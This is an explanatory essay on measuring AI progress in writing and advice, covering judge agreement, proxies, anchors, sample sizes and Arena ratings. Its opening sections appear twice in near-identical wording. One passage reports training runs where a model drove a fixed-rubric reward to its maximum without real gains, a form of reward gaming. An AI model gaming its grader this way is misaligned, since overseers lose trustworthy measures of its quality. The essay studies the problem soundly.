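# Measuring AI progress in writing, advice and other work without an answer key

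## What makes progress in writing and advice hard to measure

Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many of the best-known benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy. A program can compare an answer with the known result, run code against its tests, or check a formal proof, and anyone who reruns it gets the same mark. A task that a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong is called a verifiable task.

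A short story has no answer key, and neither does a reply to someone who asks whether to leave a job. A person has to read the text and judge it, and another reader may judge it differently. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming makes up 56.4% of real use, citing a study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues.

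The two kinds of task don't divide neatly by subject. Health advice is open-ended, but a grader can check whether an answer lists all the side effects of the treatment it suggests, which is a much more objective test than whether a story has a clear plot structure. Even when a text's claims can be checked, checking them can be slow. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

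### Why the answer key is missing

Fiction is hard to score because judges disagree about what is good. Even careful readers may differ over whether plot or prose matters more. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on creative text and concludes that disagreement is inherent in judging it, rather than noise from careless annotators. If that is right, better training for readers can only partly reduce the disagreement, and a story's score depends partly on who judged it.

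Strategic advice may well have a right answer, but nobody knows it yet. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test. A company that enters a new market on a model's advice also has to wait years for the results, and by then newer models will have replaced the one that gave the advice. The company will also never see what would have happened had it stayed out.

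Counselling and persuasion are hard to grade from a transcript because their success depends on how they affect another person. A good reply to someone in distress leaves that person less distressed, and a persuasive argument changes somebody's mind. A grader can judge whether a reply seems warm but has to guess how it affected the person, since the same reply may comfort one person and irritate another.

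*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that certain qualities are not contained in the text itself. One model labelled texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and had to write down the rule, which the researchers then tested on new texts. Of 1,270 criteria, 321 were already captured well by the written rules, and results for another 884 were still improving as the models grew more capable. Results for the other 65 levelled off at a low level, and these criteria tended to concern identity, audience and social group ("comic voice" is one). The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76% of those, people agreed moderately or well. So human judges can share a standard that is hard to put into a rubric, the written list of criteria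 graders use to score a response.

### When judges disagree

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when the same judge repeats it or another judge makes it. Judges can be more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators scored some questions twice and gave the same score 82% of the time, but agreement between different annotators was only modest on some dimensions.

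Raw agreement flatters judges, because two people who choose at random will sometimes agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers compare pairs of stories and pick the same winner in 70% of pairs. If each reader picks the first story half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. If both readers instead pick the longer story 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). The same 70% then gives a kappa of about 0.06, because the readers agree only slightly more often than their shared preference for longer stories would produce by chance.

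Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. Motwani and colleagues asked three professional annotators to compare stories from a model before and after training. The annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons. But three people who each independently chose the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time would be unanimous on about 37.6% of comparisons. If the unanimity figure refers to the overall verdict, kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.708 − 0.376)/(1 − 0.376), or about 0.53. That is close to the value of about 0.6 that Motwani and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, give as typical of experts judging creative writing.

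How much people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. *ICLE++* (2026) reports agreement of 0.755, on a statistic closely related to kappa, for the overall quality of language learners' essays. Spangher and colleagues list 0.19 for the originality of jokes, and an average of 0.17 across 48 studies of manuscript review. The studies differ in design, so I would not read much into small gaps between these numbers, but essay graders have a settled convention to follow, which judges of originality lack.

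## What makes progress in writing and advice hard to measure

Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many of the best-known benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy. A program can compare an answer with the known result, run code against tests, or check a formal proof line by line, and repeating the check gives the same score. Tasks that a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong are called verifiable tasks.

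A short story has no answer key, and neither does a reply to someone who asks whether to leave a job. Someone has to read the text and judge it, and the next reader may judge it differently. Open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming makes up 56.4% of real use of AI models, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT.

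The two kinds of task don't divide neatly by subject. Health advice is open-ended, but a grader can check whether an answer lists all the side effects of the treatment it suggests, which is a much more objective test than whether a story has a clear plot structure. Checkable claims can still take a long time to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

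### Why the answer key is missing

Progress in fiction is hard to measure because judges disagree about what is good. One careful reader may care most about plot and another about prose. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on creative text and concludes that disagreement is a structural property of judging it, rather than noise in the ratings. If that is right, training readers better can reduce the disagreement only so far, and a story's score depends partly on who judged it.

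Strategic advice, by contrast, may well have a right answer, but nobody knows it yet. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test. A company that enters a new market on a model's advice also has to wait years for results, and by then newer models will probably have replaced the one that gave the advice. Even then, the company won't know what would have happened if it had stayed out.

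Counselling and persuasion are hard to grade because success depends on their effect on another person. A good reply to someone in distress leaves that person less distressed, and a persuasive argument changes somebody's mind. A grader can judge from the transcript whether a reply seems warm, but has to guess what effect it had, and the same reply may comfort one person and irritate another.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, offer some evidence that certain qualities depend on things outside the text. They had one model label texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote down the rule, which the researchers then tested on new texts. Of 1,270 criteria, the written rules already worked well for 321 and were still improving for 884 as the models grew more capable.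 For the other 65, performance levelled off at a low level. These criteria tended to concern identity, audience and social group ("comic voice" is one). The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76% of those, people agreed moderately or well. So human judges can share a standard that is hard to put into a rubric, the written list of criteria a grader uses to score a response.

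### When judges disagree

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. Judges can be consistent with themselves but still disagree with each other. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators scored some questions twice and gave the same score 82% of the time, but agreement between different annotators was only modest on some dimensions.

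Raw agreement flatters judges, because two people who choose at random will sometimes agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers compare pairs of stories and pick the same winner in 70% of pairs. If each reader picks the first story half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both readers instead pick the longer story 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). The same 70% then gives a kappa of about 0.06, which means the readers agree very little beyond their shared preference for longer stories.

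Correcting for chance agreement makes a difference to real results. Motwani and colleagues asked three professional annotators to compare stories from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons. But three annotators who each chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, independently of one another, would be unanimous on about 37.6% of comparisons. If the unanimity figure refers to the overall verdict, kappa is (0.708 − 0.376)/(1 − 0.376), or about 0.53. That is close to the figure of roughly 0.6 for experts judging creative writing, which Motwani and colleagues cite from Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams.

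How much people agree varies a lot with what they are judging. *ICLE++* (2026) reports agreement of 0.755, on a measure closely related to kappa, for the overall quality of language learners' essays. Spangher and colleagues list 0.19 for the originality of jokes and an average of 0.17 across 48 studies of manuscript review. The studies differ in design, so small gaps between such numbers mean little, but the gap between the essay figure and the other two is large.

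Averaging scores from more judges makes them more reliable. In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators rated short Persian literary texts, and their averaged scores for originality had a reliability of 0.395. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, one annotator's scores would have a reliability of about 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take around thirty annotators per text, which few evaluations can afford.

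Unreliable judges also make progress look smaller than it is. If a new model writes the better story in 80% of pairs, and a judge picks the better story 70% of the time, the new model gets only 62% of the votes (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

### When the score measures something else

Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. A measurement can give the same result every time and still lack validity, as a word count would if it were used to judge stories. Motwani and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, and kept testing both that criterion and the story as a whole. Scores on the single criterion kept rising, but overall quality rose until about step 100 and then fell.

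Each criterion there served as a proxy test, which measures something easier to score that people assume will track the quality they care about. Proxy tests are common in this field, and many are reasonable. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares them to judging footballers by their running speed. Faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody would pick a team on speed alone. Optimising hard for a proxy makes the mismatch worse, because a model can score higher on the test while losing the quality it was meant to track.

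Ceiling effects also make progress hard to measure. When many systems score near the top of a scale, it can no longer separate them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. Rubrics for stories can also have a ceiling. Once every model writes a clear plot with consistent characters, points for clarity and consistency no longer separate the models, even if one of them writes far better fiction.

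Most AI scores also lack units of equal size, unlike a thermometer, where one more degree is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first person is probably better at maths, but not 50% better. Such a score supports a ranking, but a ranking can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because it leaves out the size of each step.

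Motwani and colleagues showed how much a measured improvement can depend on the grader. They had three AI graders, which are language models that score or compare other models' output, evaluate the same trained model against the same starting point. On a chess-style rating that began at 1,000, the model gained 577 points with one grader, 524 with another and 105 with the third. The researchers warn that such ratings are not comparable across graders. The third grader also gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the original (40.0 against 40.8), although it chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

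### The same gap in training

Developers also use automatic checks to teach models, so a missing answer key may slow progress itself. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, explains that it is attractive because developers can check the final result of each attempt without having to show the model how to reach it.

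Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, when checking is fast, easy to do in bulk and low in noise, and when solutions can be ranked. People don't agree on what good fiction is, and a strategy takes too long to check. Counselling fails almost every condition, since a person has to make each check. Wei supports the law by noting that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This supports the law less than it seems to, because researchers mostly build benchmarks for things they can check, so the solved ones would be checkable however much progress AI had made in fiction.

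Where no program can judge, developers use a substitute, such as an AI grader with a rubric or a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to predict which answer people would like. Motwani and colleagues work out how much a fallible judge can contribute. If a judge picks between two drafts, the expected gain in quality is

gain = (average quality difference between drafts) × (judge's accuracy − ½)

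with the accuracy weighted towards pairs that differ more. Take drafts that differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect judge gains 0.1 per choice, and one who is right 70% of the time gains 0.04. The gain disappears if the drafts become equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and it turns negative if the model learns to write things that the judge wrongly prefers. Something like that last case turned up in their training runs with a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, while the model's win rate against its original version showed no consistent improvement. (Another AI grader supplied the win rate, so that too is a proxy.)

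A substitute can still work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small model in several ways, with 5,000 prompts each time:

| Training | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | Open-ended conversation, average of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 15 |
| Maths problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 47 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 70 |

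Training on checked maths improved conversation, but the gains levelled off far below those from training with the reward model. The reward model was never given a reference answer, yet training with it nearly matched training with the automatic check on maths and code, so the lack of an answer key doesn't rule out training. However, an AI grader produced the conversation scores, and the grader and the reward model may both favour replies that people wouldn't. The gap in conversation scores remained after a correction for length and formatting.

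### Slow models or poor instruments

Many people who follow the field think progress in writing, advice and strategy is slower than in mathematics and code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that AI is improving rapidly at verifiable tasks, perhaps past the level of top experts, while lagging at creative and strategic ones. Motwani and colleagues write that the gap has widened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR similarly found that models did worse on judgement than on coding.

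Models may be improving more slowly at writing and advice because developers have a strong training signal for code and a weak one for stories. But noisy judges, scales on which models already score near the top, and poor proxies would also make fast progress look slow. It is unclear what "slower" means when progress is measured in solved problems in one field and votes in the other, with no common unit. The speed of progress is disputed even on tasks with answer keys. Lewis suspects that the acceleration of 2024, which appears in figures from both METR and the research group Epoch AI, may come from a flaw that the two measures share. Determining whether the apparent lag in writing and advice is real or a product of the measures requires knowing how each measure works and where it goes wrong.

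## Planning measurements that stay comparable from year to year

Suppose a researcher scores AI fiction every year to see whether it is improving. The prompts, readers and scoring scale may change between rounds along with the models, and any of these changes can affect the scores. To make the rounds comparable, the researcher has to decide at the start what will stay the same.

### Prompts and anchors

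Freezing the prompts means giving every model the same prompts in every round, so that scores don't rise just because the prompts got easier. Preference arenas, the public sites where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, lack this protection because users bring their own questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* dataset contains 128,287 arena comparisons, and almost no prompt in it was given to more than one pair of models.

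Developers may train on frozen prompts once they are public. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of how readers judge AI short stories, took most of its prompts from Reddit and used only ones posted after the known training cut-offs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. That works for one round, but the next generation of models may have been trained on the same posts. A longer project can keep its frozen prompts private and add a few new ones each year. If models improve much more on the old prompts than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

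An anchor is a fixed text, model or human baseline that judges rate again in every round. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reused the exact prompts from a 2024 study of AI-written essays and reran one of that study's models, Mistral-7B. Because the model and prompts were the same, any systematic difference between the 2024 and 2026 texts would have to come from the set-up, such as the software or sampling settings. Anyone can rerun Mistral-7B because its weights are public. Companies withdraw their older commercial models, so a project also needs to save those models' outputs.

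Human texts are useful anchors because they let evaluators compare AI writing with something AI didn't produce. Unpublished texts are safer, since models may have trained on published stories and readers may recognise them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends borrowing whole systems of human judging. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and a short-story contest could judge AI fiction in a similar way. But a contest result depends on that year's entries, so it is a less stable anchor than a fixed set of stories.

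The choice of anchor model matters about as much as the choice of AI grader, according to Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They tried 22 models as anchors on a benchmark of 750 prompts. Mid-ranked anchors generally worked best, while the strongest and weakest models worked poorly. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the other models.

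Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor has to move up as models improve, because a mid-ranked model doesn't stay mid-ranked. That conflicts with keeping the anchor fixed to measure a trend. One way to resolve this is to overlap anchors, adding a stronger one while the old one still wins a fair share of comparisons. Suppose the new anchor beats the old one 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, and a later model beats the new anchor at the same rate. If odds multiply along the chain, the later model should beat the old anchor at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The link between the anchors is the weak point, because any error in it carries over to every later comparison.

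### Outputs, judges and re-rating

A model asked twice for a story writes two different stories, and one may be much better. Sampling several outputs per prompt protects against mistaking a lucky draw for a good model. On a fixed budget, however, extra prompts usually help more than extra outputs. The uncertainty in the average gap between two models is roughly

variance = (variation between prompts / number of prompts) + (variation between outputs / total outputs)

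If the variance between prompts and the variance between outputs for the same prompt both equal 1, the average score has a variance of 0.02 with 100 prompts and one output each, but 0.06 with 20 prompts and five outputs each. A few repeated outputs are still useful, because without them nobody can tell how much outputs for the same prompt vary. The researcher has to fix the number of outputs per prompt in advance and keep all of them, because scoring a single output one year and the best of five the next would raise scores even if the model had not improved.

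Blinding keeps a model's reputation from influencing judges' scores. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), annotators saw two anonymous responses in random order. The researchers hid the model's name, the experimental condition, the automated scores and the other annotators' ratings. Hiding the scores and ratings keeps each judgement independent, and random ordering keeps a preference for the first text from favouring one model. A study that runs for years should also hide the date of each text and mix old texts with new ones, because judges who expect improvement may rate newer texts higher.

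Judges, whether people or AI graders, also change over time, and researchers can detect this by re-rating old outputs. If last year's stories averaged 7.0 when first rated and average 6.5 now, the judges have become half a point stricter, and this year's scores for new stories should be raised by about that much. This correction assumes that the judges became stricter by the same amount on all stories, which researchers can test by re-rating both good and bad ones. A small sample is enough for a routine yearly check, but a new rubric or a new set of graders calls for a much larger one, scored under both the old system and the new.

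### How many comparisons are enough

Small improvements take a surprising number of votes to detect. Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for a pairwise test. With a 5% two-sided test, which wrongly reports a difference between equal models 5% of the time, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

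n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²)

where the margin is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a model that wins 55% of the time, the margin is 0.05 and n is 7.84/0.01, or about 780 comparisons. A 60% win rate needs only about 190 to 200, but a 52.5% win rate needs more than 3,000, because halving the margin quadruples the number. Ties don't count towards the total. If a fifth of votes are ties, the 780 becomes about 980.

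Many studies collect far fewer votes. Lee argues that an inconclusive result often means only that the study was too small, although people read it as a sign that the models are equally good. Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before committing to a full study, though a pilot that small can estimate it only roughly.

Comparing two models through an anchor takes even more prompts, because a prompt on which both models beat the anchor doesn't show which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 informative prompts (their figure is lower than 780 because they use a one-sided test). With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts were informative, so the total rises to 1,372, more than the 750 in the benchmark. Even with their best anchor, the comparison would need about 1,000.

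All these numbers assume that the votes are independent, and votes from the same reader usually aren't. A reader who likes short sentences will keep choosing the model that writes them, so that reader's twentieth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new. Prompts cause the same problem, since a prompt that happens to suit one model pushes every reader's vote the same way. For groups of equal size, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

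1 + (votes per group − 1) × correlation within the group

With 20 votes per reader and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and 780 votes become about 1,520.

In the short-story study, seven readers each judged the same 20 pairs of stories by GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and chose GPT-5's story in 60% of the 140 votes. If the votes had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 52% to 68%, which would count as a real preference. After allowing for clustering by reader and by story pair, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports an interval of 43% to 78%, about as wide as 30 independent votes would give. Adding readers would have narrowed the interval far more than adding stories, because readers differed so much that even unlimited stories judged by the same seven readers would have left an uncertainty of roughly 12 points either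 way.

Clustering by prompt is less of a problem for arenas. Lee found that it barely affected the uncertainty on Chatbot Arena, where prompts seldom repeat. This turnover of prompts makes arenas hard to compare over time, but it also makes their votes more independent. Lee's check did not cover clustering by voter.

### Absolute scores and relative ratings

Judges can give each story a mark from 0 to 10, or they can read two stories and pick the better one. Absolute marks make it easy to track progress because a new model's average can be added to last year's chart. But they rely on judges using the scale in the same way every year, and they can bunch near the top, which hides further improvement. Pairwise choices avoid both problems, because a stricter judge is stricter with both stories and a better story can always win.

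The drawback is that relative ratings depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose three models are rated −1, 0 and +1 on a scale that sets the average to zero. If a new model joins 2 points above the best of them, all the ratings must shift down by 0.75 to bring the average back to zero. The original three are then rated −1.75, −0.75 and +0.25, even though their writing has not changed.

Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark switched from scoring stories individually to comparing them in pairs. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements: a character, object, core concept, attribute, action, method, setting, timeframe, motivation and tone. Seven AI graders scored each story on a 16-question rubric covering literary quality and the use of the elements, and the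 model's result was its mean score on a scale from 0 to 10. In the later version, AI graders choose between two stories written to the same elements. A statistical model turns these choices into ratings centred on zero and re-estimates the ratings whenever the set of language models changes.

Epoch AI responded by freezing its copy of the data at the 8 August 2025 leaderboard, which covered 50 models. It uses these scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks into a single estimate of each model's general ability. The index requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1. A mark out of 10 converts easily, but a rating relative to a changing pool of models doesn't correspond to a fixed level of performance. Mixing the two could have made a change in the pool look like a change in a model's ability.

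Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* lists two versions after the August release, from September and November 2025, that still used the 0–10 scale, although Epoch AI calls the August release the last with absolute scores. Those versions raised the story length to 600–800 words, expanded the rubric to 18 questions and brought in new graders. They also replaced the simple average with one that penalises weaknesses, under which equally weighted marks of 9 and 4 combine to 6.25 instead of 6.5. Scores from November therefore weren't comparable with those from August, and freezing the data was sensible even before the switch to pairwise ratings. The drawback is that the index no longer gets data on new models from this benchmark.

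Mazur's new ratings could still support a long-running trend if they were tied to something fixed. A win rate against one unchanging set of stories always lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't move when other models join the pool. Epoch's own index uses a similar device. Its scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Other models' values may still shift slightly when new results come in.)

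### What "fast" and "slow" can mean

Good anchors and enough votes can establish that this year's model writes better than last year's. Whether progress is fast is harder to say, because most scores support only an order. Suppose a model's win rate against a fixed anchor goes from 50% to 70% to 85% over two years:

| Round | Win rate | Odds of winning | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
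| Second | 70% | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Third | 85% | 5.7 | 1.73 |

The second, third and fourth columns describe the same votes, but progress slows down in the second, speeds up in the third and is almost steady in the fourth, which is the scale that Bradley–Terry ratings use to turn votes into scores. Comparing fields is harder still, because maths scores and readers' votes are not measured in the same unit.

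Win rates against a fixed anchor are worth reporting because they mean something without any further theory. If readers preferred the anchor's stories half the time in 2026 and only 15% of the time in 2028, that is a fact about readers' choices, and anyone can decide how much it matters. But win rates measure how often a story wins, not how much better it is. A model that is only slightly better could win nearly every time if every reader notices the difference.

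Another approach is to measure tasks by how long they take people. METR reports the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and an hour is the same unit in every field. This is harder to apply to writing, because someone first has to decide what counts as completing the task. A novelist can spend a week on a bad chapter, so the hours mean little unless judges also agree on a standard of quality. Using human time also doesn't settle which scale is right. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length, so steady progress on the index meant exponential growth in task length.

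Some findings hold on any of these scales. For example, if readers choose AI stories over a fixed set of professional ones 40% of the time one year and 55% the next, the models have overtaken that set. If the human baselines in two fields are of similar standing, the dates when models overtook them are a better basis for judging whether AI is progressing more slowly in one field than the other than the slopes of two unrelated charts.

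## Crowd votes: turning preferences into ratings and reading the trend

The largest collection of votes on AI writing comes from Arena. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under the research group LMSYS, and later went by LMArena. By November 2026, its creative-writing leaderboard alone drew on 1.5 million votes. The voters are members of the public who come to try the models for free.

### From votes to ratings

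A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site, side by side and labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Arena also sorts prompts into categories, such as creative writing, coding and maths, and publishes separate ratings for each. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own account of the site, reports that the first 240,000 votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

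A plain win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single rating and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When two models have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises that chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. A computer finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

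A single rating also hides differences in skill. If a model writes excellent comic verse but dull long fiction, its rating depends on how many users ask for verse.

### The creative-writing board

The creative-writing leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 425 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a rating of 1,525, and Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the site in February, has 1,498. Given this 27-point gap, voters comparing stories by the two models should prefer the newer model's story about 54% of the time, leaving ties aside (1/(1 + 10^(−27/400)) ≈ 0.54).

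A similar calculation can cover a whole year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro joined the site on 18 November 2025, and no model from that date or earlier now ranks above it in creative writing.

| Claude Fable 5.2 against | Joined Arena | Gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | September 2026 | 4 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 27 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 41 | 56% |

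The best model therefore wins about 56% of votes against the previous year's best. That is a modest gain in votes, but the gain in quality may be larger.

Newer models don't always rank higher. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview, from February 2025, is 71st, while GPT-5 (High), which joined the site that August, is 163rd, just ahead of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. GPT-5.1 (High) is 83rd, and the later GPT-5.2 (High) is 145th. A company can improve its models overall while their fiction gets less popular, so a chart of one company's releases could show a decline in a year when the best available writing improved.

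Ranks make these differences look larger than they are, because the models' ratings are close together. On Arena's creative-writing board of 3 March 2026, the models ranked 71st and 163rd were 88 points apart, which means the higher-ranked one would be expected to win about 62% of the time. The leader's rating that day was 1,487 ± 18, based on only 1,144 votes, and its true rank could have been from first to eighth.

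### Comparing ratings from different dates

Between the March and November boards, the top creative-writing rating rose from 1,487 to 1,525, but not all 38 points should be read as progress. The March leader was an Anthropic model, probably a version of Claude Opus 4.6. If so, its rating has since risen 11 points without any change to the model, and the real gain is closer to 27. Over the same months, the board grew from 318 to 425 models, and the number of votes almost doubled.

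The problem gets worse over longer periods. Stanford HAI's history of Arena's overall ratings starts with OpenAI's top model at 1,322 in 2023 and reaches 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A gain of 181 points would mean a 74% win rate against the older model. The history lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the leading model of May 2023, but LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) post rated that version at 1,201 in December 2023. Since that version never changed, the difference of about 120 points must come from the scale, the method, the voters or the other models. A chart that joined the old published ratings to the new ones would therefore considerably overstate progress.

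The same post describes how retiring a model can distort its rating. The March version of GPT-4 was 49 points ahead of the June version that replaced it. Users may have preferred the March version, but LMSYS also suggested that the voters had changed since July, or that the comparison was unfair because the retired version had never faced the newer models. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes and compare the two directly. On the creative-writing board of November 2026, the June version ranks slightly higher (290th, against 302nd for the March version).

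Comparing the speed of progress in writing with that in maths or code is even harder. Ratings on different Arena boards aren't directly comparable, because each board has its own votes and its own pool of models, and the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. The leader of the coding board had 1,563 in May, the leader of the maths board had 1,537 on 22 November, and the leader of the separate board for building web pages had 1,854 in December. These ratings don't show that models are better at maths or coding than at fiction, and top ratings from single dates can't give a rate of gain. A fair comparison would measure the gap between the same two models, one old and one new, on each of the two boards being compared.

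### Style control

Voters tend to like long answers with plenty of formatting, so a model can gain votes by writing more rather than better. Arena's remedy is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains as an addition to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B) + length effect × difference in length + formatting effects × differences in formatting

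Here the ratings are on the natural-logarithm scale, before conversion to the 400-point scale. The formatting terms cover headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones. A single fit to the votes estimates both the ratings and the style effects. If long answers win more often regardless of which model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage and the ratings no longer include it.

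Length mattered far more than formatting. Its estimated effect was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Assuming these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of about 43 rating points, more than the year's progress in creative writing. On the overall board of summer 2024, the correction left the top model in place but lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

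Style control can remove credit for real quality. LMSYS warns that length may go along with quality, as when an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning. The same may be true of fiction, where a longer story can have room for a better plot. Style control can also miss habits that voters happen to like but that are neither length nor formatting, such as ornate metaphor. The effect of style also varies by task, which is why Arena returned its search board to the calculation without style control in August 2025.

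Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts which answer wins a vote. Using 11 surface features and no information about meaning, a predictor tested on about 98,000 pairs of answers ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. For closely matched models, this fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% when predicting from the models' identities. An effect of that size could reorder models that are a few points apart, but it is too small to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner at the top of the board.

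### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies care about their place on Arena, which gives them a reason to work on the rating itself. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the board.)

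Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

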